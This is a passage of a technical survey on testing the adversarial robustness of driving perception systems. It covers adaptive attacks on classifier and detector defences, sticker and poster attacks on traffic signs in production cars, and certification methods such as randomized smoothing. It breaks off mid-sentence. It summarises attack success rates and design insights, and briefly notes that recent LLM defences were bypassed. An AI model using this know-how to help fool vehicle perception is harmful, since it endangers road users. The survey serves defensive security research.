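Most of the experience with adaptive testing comes from image classifiers. The designers of a defence would typically test it against a fixed set of known attacks and report that accuracy stayed high. Other researchers then studied the defence and built attacks for it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Two used adversarial training, and the other seven relied on gradient masking, which deprives an attack algorithm of the gradient it follows. The paper's new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the seventh partially, within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen.

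Designers responded by trying adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues tested thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They chose the defences for variety, so the result does not estimate what share of all defences would fail. It does show that a designer's own attempt to break a defence can be much weaker than an outsider's. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also got past twelve recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time.

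### Defences for object detectors

An object detector finds and names the things in a picture. The usual attack on one is a patch, a printed pattern that makes the detector miss the person or sign carrying it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences on pedestrian detection in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They generated 94 patches with 13 attack methods and pasted them into photographs to make 94,000 test images. They scored each detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

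On this fixed test, all nine defences without a formal proof raised average precision, from 30.7 with no defence to 56.2 with the weakest (DIFFender) and 76.5 with the best (NutNet). These averages understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the patch. With a defence called PAD, one detector averaged 69 across all the attacks but only 41 against the most damaging one.

Zheng and colleagues then attacked the defences with full knowledge of how each one worked, and concluded that such attacks "can substantially bypass existing defenses". SAC, a defence that had doubled average precision on the fixed test, was easy to bypass. NutNet had done best on the fixed test and DIFFender worst, but NutNet was more susceptible to these attacks, so a buyer relying on the fixed test would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

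PAD held up well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes it hard for an attacker to compute useful gradients, and they attribute DIFFender's resistance to its randomness. Athalye and colleagues got around both kinds of obstacle in 2018, so it is hard to say whether PAD is robust or no one has yet tried a good enough attack. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a car, and in tests with printed patches it tended to mistake people for patches.

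A defence can fail even when no attacker has adapted to it. With SAC, average precision was 4.2 against one kind of patch from outside the dataset. Retraining SAC on the new dataset, which did not contain that patch, raised this to 71.3, so training on varied attacks can help against unfamiliar ones. The same retraining raised average precision with another defence only from 18.3 to 22.4. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) claims in its title that one outfit is enough to beat several defences in the physical world.

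All of this evidence concerns components. The detectors processed photographs, or frames from a phone camera held a few metres from a printed patch, and no vehicle acted on their output.

### The network inside OpenPilot

OpenPilot is Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, and the driver remains responsible for the car while using it. Its main network, Supercombo, estimates the distance to the car in front, among other things. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed Supercombo recorded drives after altering the part of each frame that showed the car in front.

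When that car was within 20 metres, random noise produced an average error of 0.30 metres. The strongest attack, a version of projected gradient descent, produced an average error of 34.45 metres, more than a hundred times as much. Between 20 and 40 metres the errors were 0.01 and 8.43 metres. A tester who had only sampled noise would have thought the network very steady. (Chen and colleagues do not say whether noise and attack changed the pixels by the same amount, so the ratio shouldn't be taken as a pure measure of what searching adds.)

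They then tried several defences. The table gives the average error under that strongest attack, in metres; a negative number means that the network underestimated the distance to the leading car.

| Defence | Leading car at 0–20 m | Leading car at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.04 | −21.25 |
| Training on a mix of attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 |
| Image repair with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −3.77 |

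Each defence removes most of the error at close range, but the defences have drawbacks. Random resizing makes distant cars seem more than 20 metres closer than they are. The network trained on a mix of attacks did well in this comparison, but under plain noise it misjudged distant cars by 43 metres on average. Repairing an image takes one to two seconds.

More importantly, Chen and colleagues describe no attack designed against a defended network. They tested the defences on images they had altered beforehand, which is the kind of fixed test that the classifier defences used to pass. The improvement from 34 metres to about 5 is therefore an upper limit on how much these defences would help against an attacker who knows about them, and the table does not show how far below that limit the true value lies.

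In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested YOLOv8, a widely used detector separate from OpenPilot's network, on stop-sign photographs. This time random noise did more damage than the attack that had most harmed the distance estimates. Average precision fell to 70.5% under the noise but only to 95.1% under the attack. A one-step version of that attack, which is normally weaker, lowered it to 72.7%. The multi-step version probably did less damage because it was poorly matched to the detector or because the changes differed in size, so I would not read the 95.1% as robustness.

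Training on one attack even made the stop-sign detector more vulnerable to another. Its score under the one-step attack fell from 72.7% with no defence to 40.8% after training on examples from a sticker-style attack.

### Small errors that lead to a collision

Perception can also be tested by its effect on driving. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for perception errors that would score highly on the usual metrics and still make the vehicle crash. They tested two planners in the CARLA driving simulator, using five scenarios such as turning left across oncoming traffic.

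The testers first made the system robust to ordinary mistakes. They used a perception error model like that of Innes and Ramamoorthy to generate typical errors of a camera-and-lidar detector, and adjusted the settings until 100 random samples in each scenario produced no collisions. By the zero-failure rule, this result supports a collision rate below about 3% per scenario.

The search started with a simulated perception system that missed another car for the whole scenario, causing a crash. The program then cut the period of missed detections to the shortest one that still caused the crash. After that, it made small random changes, filling in missed detections and shifting positions slightly, and kept a change only if the perception score rose and the vehicle still crashed.

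In the left turn, one missed detection was enough to make the planner crash, even with 389 correct detections whose average position error was 6 centimetres. The sequence scored 0.98 on a standard metric where perfect perception scores 1. Most of the sequences the search found scored above the 99th percentile of the real detector's results. The exception was simple lane-following, where the planner crashed only after about 150 missed detections and the score was 0.81.

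Under the error model, these error sequences were more plausible than at least 95% of those from real recordings. But when Sadeghi and colleagues disturbed them at random, the crashes soon disappeared while the perception scores stayed high, so each sequence seems to occupy a small, isolated region. A point can have a high probability density even when the small region around it has very little total probability. Sadeghi and colleagues say they can't show whether the total probability of such failures is above or below a given safety threshold. Their planners resemble system B from the previous section, except that they have found a few members of S.

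This result comes from simulation and concerns the planner. The program wrote the errors directly into the perception system's output. An attacker on a street would need an object that causes exactly those errors at exactly those moments, and the experiment provides no evidence that one exists.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

Engineers also search for failures without any attacker in mind. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way a system can fail, and Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied it to lidar perception in rain. They added simulated rain, which removes some laser returns and scatters others, to 123 recorded 20-second street scenes in clear weather. The search earned a higher reward for a more probable sequence of disturbances, provided that the sequence made perception lose a vehicle, misplace it by more than 2 metres or badly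 mispredict its path.

In heavy rain, the search found a failure in 51.2% of scenes, compared with 25.1% for random sampling with the same number of iterations. In lighter rain the gap was much smaller, 31.7% compared with 22.1%. The search took 90 minutes per scene and random sampling took 60, so part of the search's lead may come from extra computing time.

An existing attack that deletes the laser points most important to the detector caused failures in 69.1% of scenes, more than either other method. It removed about 8% of the points on the vehicle concerned, compared with about 0.04% for the stress test. Delecki and colleagues consider deletions on that scale unlikely on a real road, which counts against the attack for their purpose. A security tester would instead ask whether anyone could cause the deletions on purpose. Stress testing looks for the most probable part of the failure set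 F, but an attacker may be unable to cause those failures if, for example, they depend on rain falling in a particular pattern.

### Do distance and angle defeat sign attacks?

In July 2017, Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They pointed out that a camera in a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles. The altered stop signs they photographed fooled a network from only a few of those positions. If nobody could make a pattern that worked from most positions, adversarial examples might pose little practical danger to autonomous vehicles.

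The first response came within days, when Athalye, then at OpenAI, printed a picture of a kitten that a classifier mistook for a computer over a range of sizes and angles. He had optimised the picture over many simulated views at once rather than one. Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues used the same idea to design stickers for a real stop sign, and the stickers misled a classifier in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

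Lu and colleagues reasonably objected that Eykholt's classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign, which removes much of the effect of distance. They tried the same signs on two standard detectors, which also have to locate the sign, and neither was fooled. But by December 2017 they had built new patterns that fooled both detectors, including some on physical signs. Their original claim was true of the attacks that existed that summer, but it stopped being true once they designed attacks for the harder conditions.

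How well an attack works still depends on distance. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) printed stop signs carrying three published attacks and measured outdoors how often each one hid the sign from the detector it was designed for. One attack succeeded in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. Another succeeded in 89% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3% at 15 to 20 metres. Whether the car still stops depends on how it responds to a sign it detects only briefly.

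### Published attacks on cars in production

Wang and colleagues then tested the three attacks on commercially sold cars. The attacks were Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), developed by Eykholt and colleagues, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. The team borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. Each car used a camera to read signs and displayed them to the driver. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, giving five combinations of car and sign.

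The original code was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from their inventors. On the original detectors, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE attacks worked about as often as the inventors had reported, and SIB worked more often. Because the software in the cars is secret, the team designed the stickers against two openly available detectors and hoped they would work on the cars too. Each car drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun.

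The tests covered all 30 combinations of three attacks, two open detectors and five pairs. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, so the overall attack success rate was 6.67%. The attacks' inventors had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

| Attack | Transfer success reported by its inventors | Successful runs on production cars |
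|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |

Success on open research models was evidently a poor guide to success on these cars, since the attack with the best record on those models never worked on them, while the attack with the worst record did.

Part of the reason may be a feature the team discovered during the study and called spatial memorization. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, because one lapse lets the car record the sign, while an attack that makes the car see a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

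Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch i with probability fᵢ. If the stretches are independent, then

P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a success rate of one half in each, a hiding attack works 3% of the time and a fake sign 97% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to their measurements on open detectors, RP2's success at hiding a stop sign from its target detector fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. Both adjusted rates are probably too low, because the formula ignores that a sticker that has just worked at 20 metres is more likely than average to work at 15.

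An improved version of the 2017 argument therefore holds. Changing distance protects a car with a memory against hidden signs, at least when the stickers' designers didn't know about the memory, but the same memory makes fake signs more dangerous.

However, memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without memory recognised the stop sign despite all six stickers, and the car that missed the sign twice had memory.

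### Robust cars, or attacks made for something else?

The tests on production cars are the best evidence against assuming that laboratory success rates apply to real vehicles. A sticker that fools a downloaded detector will most likely have no effect on a given car, and the claim that a few stickers can blind all modern cars does not hold for the four tested.

Three runs without a successful attack are weak evidence about any single combination, though, because by the zero-failure rule they are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably have given the same results, as the camera already has many chances to see the sign during each approach, and that the light would have changed too much over the ten hours that 30 runs per sign would take. Both points are reasonable, but neither narrows the interval. They also estimate that their results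 apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That share includes every such car from five brands, whatever its software, but the team tested only four models.

The average of 6.67% is also only the chance that a combination picked at random from the 30 will work. Someone who owned the vulnerable car model and tried the six altered stop signs on it would have found, within an afternoon, two that hid the sign on all three passes.

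The team did not adapt any of the 30 combinations to the car being tested, or change a sticker after it failed. The 28 failed attacks therefore show that these cars resist stickers made for other detectors. That result is equally consistent with real robustness and with a weakness elsewhere. The classifier defences looked just as good when they had been tested only against attacks made for something else.

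Later work on fake signs points towards the second possibility. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* includes tests on two production cars from leading brands, with ten drives past each poster on a sunny afternoon. An observer on the back seat watched the displays, which showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign that did not exist in 97% of runs. The researchers moved the car away after every run to clear its memory, so one success could not carry over to the next. They had designed their posters against an open detector too, so the attack worked without being adapted to the product. The contrast with the 6.67% is consistent with the effect of the memory, but the cars and the attack methods also differed, and nobody has compared hidden and fake signs on the same cars.

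An older paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported altered speed-limit signs that consistently misled a production car in real driving. All three sets of results are based on what real vehicles displayed to their drivers. They don't include a driverless car missing a stop because of a sticker, and a vehicle with the junction in its map may not need to detect the sign.

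*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a search that uses only a detector's confidence scores and a fixed number of queries. It suppressed 77.5% of detections under the paper's own test protocol. An attacker adapting a patch to a production car would not see confidence scores, because the dashboard shows only whether the car detected a sign, and each query would require another drive past. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, or roughly 20 queries an hour.

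## Can random sampling be made to bound the worst case?

A manufacturer has much better access to its network than an attacker who has to drive past a sign for every query, because it can run the network on millions of images, read its internal values and compute its gradients. Several research groups have tried to use this access to turn random samples into a worst-case claim that covers every input within a given distance of an image. Their methods differ mainly in what they assume about the space between the samples.

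### Estimating the steepest slope

A classifier gives each class a score and outputs the class with the highest. Let g(x) be the score for "stop sign" minus the score for a rival class such as "speed limit", so the rival scores higher when g is below zero. If g is 2 on the clean image and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance nearby, it cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.2. In general, the nearest image misclassified as the rival is at least g(x)/L away, where L is the steepest slope of g in the surrounding region (its local Lipschitz constant).

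This bound would hold against every attack, known or unknown, but it requires the true L, and nobody can exhaustively search a space of thousands of dimensions for the steepest point. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead estimated L from random samples and called the score CLEVER. They picked 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image, calculated the slope of g at each, and kept the largest value. They did this 500 times, calculating 512,000 slopes in total.

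The largest slope in a sample is usually smaller than the true maximum. To correct for this, Weng and colleagues used extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods from short records. By its central theorem, the maxima of large samples, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distributions. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper endpoint. Weng and colleagues fitted it to the 500 maxima and took the fitted endpoint as L. The CLEVER score is g(x) divided by this estimate, capped at 5.

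The fit passed a standard statistical test for nearly all images. But a lower bound must never exceed the distance at which an attack has succeeded, and the CLEVER score sometimes did. For Inception-v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, the score was too high for 15% to 25% of images, depending on which wrong class the attack targeted. Weng and colleagues note that these excesses were small. For one small CIFAR-10 network, however, the average score was 0.599 when the attack targeted the most likely wrong class, while the attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.262.

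### The staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which the score fails completely. Take a fragile network and round every colour value up to the next multiple of 1/255 before the network receives it:

h(x) = ⌈255x⌉ / 255

Ordinary digital images already use these levels, so the network works as before and is just as easy to fool. But h is a step function, and on the flat part of each step a tiny change in the input doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero. The edges of the steps take up no volume, so a random point almost never lands on one. All 512,000 sampled slopes are therefore zero, and CLEVER gives the same result as it would for a network whose output never changes.

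CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which gives the function a finite slope everywhere. Suppose the ramp takes up a trillionth of each step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 512,000 sampled images contain about 1.6 billion values, and the probability that even one lands on a ramp is about 0.16%. If none does, the score is still wrong, even though the function now satisfies the theory's conditions.

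The staircase is an example of gradient masking, the practice behind most of the broken classifier defences in the previous section. Masked gradients may be close to zero, be very noisy or point in the wrong direction. Masking can also happen by accident. For instance, if a unit in the network is close to the limit of its range, the computer may round its gradient to zero. CLEVER only estimates a bound, as Goodfellow pointed out, and a tester who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished.

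Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intend the score for designers, who know how their network processes an image. A designer can skip the rounding step when calculating gradients, a technique that Athalye and colleagues had developed for attacks. With this correction, rounding the images no longer inflated the score. On a 121-layer ImageNet network, reducing each colour from eight bits to three lowered the average score from 0.142 to 0.102 when the target was the most likely wrong class.

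This solves the problem for a rounding layer the designer knows about. But training could also produce a narrow, steep region that does not belong to any particular layer, leaving the designer nothing to skip. Random samples would miss such a region just as they miss the ramps.

### Measuring the failure set

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, by Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), proposes measuring how much of an image's neighbourhood consists of errors instead of the distance to the nearest error. The tester chooses a perturbation distribution, such as random changes of up to 0.1 to every colour value. Let s(x) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that the network errs when s(x) ≥ 0. The tester then estimates the probability that s(x) ≥ 0 for a randomly perturbed image x.

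If errors are extremely rare, plain sampling will not find any. Multilevel splitting, a technique from the 1950s, reaches them in stages. In the version Webb and colleagues used, each stage is an event with a probability of about one in ten:

1. The program draws 10,000 random perturbations and calculates s for each.
2. It sets a threshold that a tenth of them reach, and discards the rest.
3. It copies the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
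4. It moves each copy through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take s below the threshold. This spreads the copies out over the region above the threshold.
5. It sets a higher threshold that a tenth of the new set reaches, and continues until the threshold gets to zero.

The estimated error probability is the product of the shares that passed each stage. If 10% of the samples pass each of six stages and 30% of the seventh set are errors, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁷.

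Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that decides whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already formally proved which of 500 requirements the network could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 requirements that could be violated and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the 172, even with ten billion samples for each. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling.

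When no violation exists, the thresholds approach zero but never reach it. The program therefore stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen limit, P_min. In one experiment the limit was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A result of zero means only that the estimate fell below P_min, so the network may still make errors. The true probability could even be above P_min, because the 10,000 copies move towards higher values of s and can miss a narrow region of errors surrounded by low values.

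Still, splitting can estimate error rates too small for any road test to demonstrate. If the noise were Gaussian and the boundary flat, an error rate of e⁻²⁵⁰ would put the nearest error 22 standard deviations away, far enough to matter to an attacker. But splitting can't establish whether the boundary is flat. Webb and colleagues say their method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, because it can miss counterexamples in a set whose probability is below P_min, or even zero.

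### Is the probability enough?

The error probability that Webb and colleagues estimate is one minus the image's probabilistic robustness, the measure that *PRBench* used to compare networks. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a different version, which requires that the network's outputs for a pair of similar inputs drawn from the real world be close with probability at least 1 − ε. They designed it for settings without an attacker, where, they argued, a failure on a highly unlikely input may be acceptable.

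*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) argues for probabilistic robustness, which measures the share of perturbations that cause errors. A worst-case test checks whether any error exists near an image, and for a large network one nearly always does, so the result doesn't help an engineer choose between two networks or estimate how often a car will fail in rain. The share of perturbations that cause errors helps with both, and an engineer can use it in a reliability calculation for the whole vehicle. Society also accepts some risk from other machines, so it seems odd to demand zero from a network. Webb and colleagues make a similar argument about the detector in an automated vehicle, which somebody has to approve or reject even though it will almost certainly not be perfect.

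Probabilistic robustness can also be a training goal. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats it as a balance between average and worst-case performance. One way to achieve this is to replace the worst loss near an image with the loss that only a small fraction ρ of perturbations exceed.

These arguments are sound for random disturbances, but an attacker will look in exactly the fraction ρ that they ignore, and its small size gives little protection. *Get Global Guarantees* points out that even a small greyscale picture of a digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours. If only one in a billion of them caused an error, more than 10¹⁹¹ would remain for an attacker to find. Zhao makes the same distinction, linking worst-case robustness to a system's security and probabilistic robustness to its safety.

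An attacker needs a failure region larger than a single image, because an error that occurs on only one exact image is useless on a road, where the distance and light keep changing. But a pattern that keeps working through those changes can still be too unlikely among random perturbations for any sample to contain it.

### Unknown noise, better tests and new training

To measure probabilistic robustness, the tester has to choose a perturbation distribution, usually without knowing which is realistic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore consider a set of distributions and report the robustness under the worst of them. They prove that the result lies between worst-case robustness and ordinary probabilistic robustness. If the set includes every distribution, even one that always produces the same perturbation, the result equals worst-case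 robustness.

In practice they search a much smaller set, of mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions whose settings a small network learns. The results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255 to each colour value, illustrate how much this leaves out:

| Perturbations | Still correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform random | 97.21% |
| Worst mixture found | 76.29% |
| Deliberate attack | 0.00% |

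The middle figure is a better guide than the first to what an unfamiliar kind of noise might do, but it is far from the last figure. It isn't a lower limit even for mixtures, because the search may miss the worst one. With seven mixture components, the search found a robustness of 84.17% for perturbations that can depend on the image and 73.25% for those that cannot. Image-dependent perturbations should be able to do at least as much damage as the others, so the search clearly did not find their worst mixture. Wang and colleagues present their measure as a conservative estimate for stochastic noise and unsophisticated random attacks, and say that it does not replace worst-case robustness.

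A finite sample also cannot prove that the share of errors near an image is below a given limit κ. It can only support that claim with some probability α of being wrong, so the guarantee depends on two thresholds, κ and α, that somebody has to justify. *Get Global Guarantees* calls this construction confusing and proposes a measure based on hypothesis testing with exact statistical methods. This can make the estimated failure probability more trustworthy, but it does not make the estimate more relevant to an attacker.

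Work on training has moved further from the attacker's problem. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) derives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and trains networks to raise it. The method generates several adversarial examples for each image and weights each in proportion to exp(−c·f), where f is the example's loss and c is a positive constant. With c = 1, an example with a loss of 4 gets about a twentieth of the weight of one with a loss of 1. The most damaging examples therefore get the least weight, whereas a designer worried about attackers would normally want them to get the most. Zhang and colleagues chose this weighting deliberately and report that it consistently improves probabilistic robustness.

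None of this work provides a bound that holds against an attacker. Wang and colleagues' measure would provide one if it covered every distribution, but calculating it would then mean solving the original worst-case problem.

### Putting the noise into the classifier

Randomized smoothing obtains a worst-case bound from random samples by changing the system as well as the test. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, set out the version that most later work builds on.

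Randomised smoothing builds a smoothed classifier G from an ordinary classifier f, preferably one trained on noisy images. To classify an image x, G makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of each copy, runs f on all of them, and returns the class that f gives most often. In the ideal case of unlimited copies, G(x) is the class that f is most likely to output for a noisy copy of x.

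Suppose f recognises the stop sign in a noisy copy with probability p, greater than one half, and treat all other answers as a single rival class. Then G answers "stop sign" for every image within a distance of

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If p is 0.99, for example, r is 2.33σ.

The proof considers what an attacker can achieve by changing the image. A change of length d moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by d, but the cloud keeps its shape and still overlaps with the old one. The failures of f had a total probability of 1 − p in the old cloud. The attacker wants them to have as much probability as possible in the new one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about telling two distributions apart, the failures gain the most if they fill everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even then,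 f still recognises the sign with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so "stop sign" keeps its majority.

The same formula appeared in the earlier discussion of Ford and colleagues' work, where it depended on a flat boundary. For a smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula guarantees the distance whatever the shape of the failure set.

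### A certificate from 100,000 samples

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, but the manufacturer can estimate it by sampling. Suppose it makes 100,000 noisy copies of an image and f recognises the stop sign in all of them. The zero-failure rule with α = 0.001 then gives, at 99.9% confidence,

p ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the certified radius is 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.95 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. If f fails on 1,000 of the 100,000 copies, the lower limit for p drops to about 0.989 and the radius drops to 2.3σ.

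The sampling assumptions that are hard to justify on the road hold here by design, because the manufacturer generates the noise and so knows its distribution exactly and can make the draws independent. The 99.9% confidence reflects only the randomness of those draws. For any given image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius, however clever the attacker is.

The radius grows very slowly with the number of samples. A million copies without a failure would raise it from 3.8σ to 4.3σ, and reaching 7.6σ, double the original radius, would take about 500 trillion. A larger σ raises the radius in proportion, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers p and eventually the accuracy of G.

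### Why the general argument does not apply

Suppose f is like system B from an earlier section, which behaves perfectly except on a set too improbable for any test to find, and a thin spike of that set touches the clean image. An attacker can then make f fail with a tiny change. But if only one noisy copy in a billion falls into the spike, the spike has practically no effect on G's majority, and the attacker cannot raise this share very much by moving the centre of the noise a short distance. Averaged over the noise, f's probability of recognising the sign can change only gradually as the image changes, whereas f's output on a single image can change abruptly.

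In the earlier argument, the attacker could also choose the distribution of inputs freely. Against a smoothed classifier, the attacker chooses only the centre of the distribution, and the system adds random noise around it. This restriction holds only if the attacker can't predict or influence the noise.

The certificate therefore covers G and not f, so a manufacturer that certified G but installed f in its cars to save time would have no certificate for the installed system. Running G is slow. At a hundred images a second, 100,000 copies of a single camera frame would take almost 17 minutes. A thousand copies would still certify a radius of 2.5σ if they all agreed, but the network would have to run a thousand times for every frame. The manufacturer could certify recorded images in advance and use fewer copies on the road, but the certified radii would then apply only to the recordings.

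A certificate computed in the car would have the advantage of working even on an image that an attacker had already altered. It would show that G gives the same answer everywhere within r of the image the camera has just delivered. If the attacker changed the image by less than r, the unaltered image is also within that range, so G would have given it the same answer. That answer could still be wrong. If G confidently mistakes a snow-covered stop sign for a billboard, the certificate guarantees only that changes smaller than r will not alter the mistake.

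### From certified distances to stickers

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified under any change of length up to 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), by Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues, raised the share to 71% by using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it.

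These changes are tiny compared with the change a sticker makes. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1, which moves the image by √3, or about 1.73. That is more than three times the certified distance of 0.5. If the attacker spreads a change of 0.5 evenly over a typical ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels, each colour value moves by about a third of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

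A sticker that covers 10 × 10 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 moves the image by about 8.7. To certify that distance with 100,000 unanimous copies, σ would have to be about 2.3. The noise would be more than twice the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise a sign through it. Larger networks and faster computers would not help, because the certificate limits the total change to the image, and a sticker changes a small area enough to exceed that limit.

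Smoothing can also be applied to object detectors, which report objects' positions as well as their names. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues did this in *Detection as Regression* (2020) by taking the median of each box coordinate over many noisy copies of the image. With σ = 0.25, a change of length 0.25 can move the median no further than the 16th or 84th percentile of the values from noisy copies of the clean image. If those percentiles are at pixels 412 and 420, the edge of the box stays between them. These certificates again cover only changes up to a given total size, so they have the same difficulty with stickers.

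### Certificates for patches

A certificate against patch attacks must hold for any change within a limited area. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi adapted smoothing for this purpose in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020). Their method classifies the image from one narrow band at a time and takes a vote over all band positions. An image 32 pixels wide has 32 positions if the band wraps around at the edge. If the bands are 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 8 of them. Changing 8 votes can reduce the winner's lead by at most 16, so if the lead is larger than that, no such patch can change the answer. Because the method counts every position instead of sampling, the certificate holds with certainty. For 5 × 5 pixel patches on CIFAR-10, it certified up to about 58% of test images.

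*PatchCleanser* (2022), by Chong Xiang and colleagues, covers parts of the image with masks large enough that at least one completely hides an attacker's patch. If the network gives the right answer under every pair of masks, the method's final answer will be right too, whatever the patch contains. On ImageNet, it certified 62.1% of test images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, placed anywhere, and classified 83.9% correctly when there was no patch.

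This is much closer to a physical attack. In a picture cropped to a stop sign 75 centimetres wide, 2% of the area corresponds to a square sticker about 11 centimetres across. For a certified image, the certificate holds whatever is printed on the sticker and however the light falls on it. It does not cover two stickers in different places, a larger sticker or a light shone over the whole sign. The other 38% of images have no certificate, and an attacker can look for one of these by choosing the sign and the viewing angle.

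For a detector that processes the whole camera frame, the limit on patch size is less of a problem. A poster 60 centimetres square, like those in the tests of fake signs, would take up about 0.7% of a 1920 × 1080 frame at 5 metres and 0.02% at 30 metres, assuming a camera field of view of about 88 degrees. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang et al., 2022) describes a certified detector that blanks out the image on one side of a line, repeats this for many lines, and combines the detections from the remaining parts, some of which will not contain the patch. The method certifies fewer objects when the patch may lie on the object itself, which is where an attacker trying to hide a stop sign would put it.

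ObjectSeeker's certificates also cover only attacks that hide an object. They don't prevent a poster from making the detector report a sign that isn't there, the kind of attack that worked on two production cars.

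## Which failure-rate claims still mean something when there is an attacker?

Where no certificate applies, a manufacturer can still measure failure rates. Whether a rate is still meaningful under attack depends on which conditions are treated as random. A tester can reasonably treat the weather at an altered sign as random, but not the pattern on the sign, because the attacker chose it.

| Example of a claim | What it leaves to chance | What it takes as given |
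|---|---|---|
| Without an attack, the car misses fewer than one stop sign in a million | Roads, traffic, weather, light | That nobody is attacking |
| This poster works on fewer than 1% of approaches | Light, weather, distance, speed | The poster |
| None of these 50 posters works on more than 2.3% of approaches | Light, weather, distance, speed | The list of posters |
| Attacks cause less than one accident per billion miles | All of the above, and whether, where and how people attack | A model of the attackers |

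### Driving without an attack

The failure rate from ordinary testing still describes ordinary driving. Let q be the share of approaches on which somebody is attacking the car, p₀ the failure rate on all other approaches, and p₁ the failure rate under attack. The overall failure rate is then

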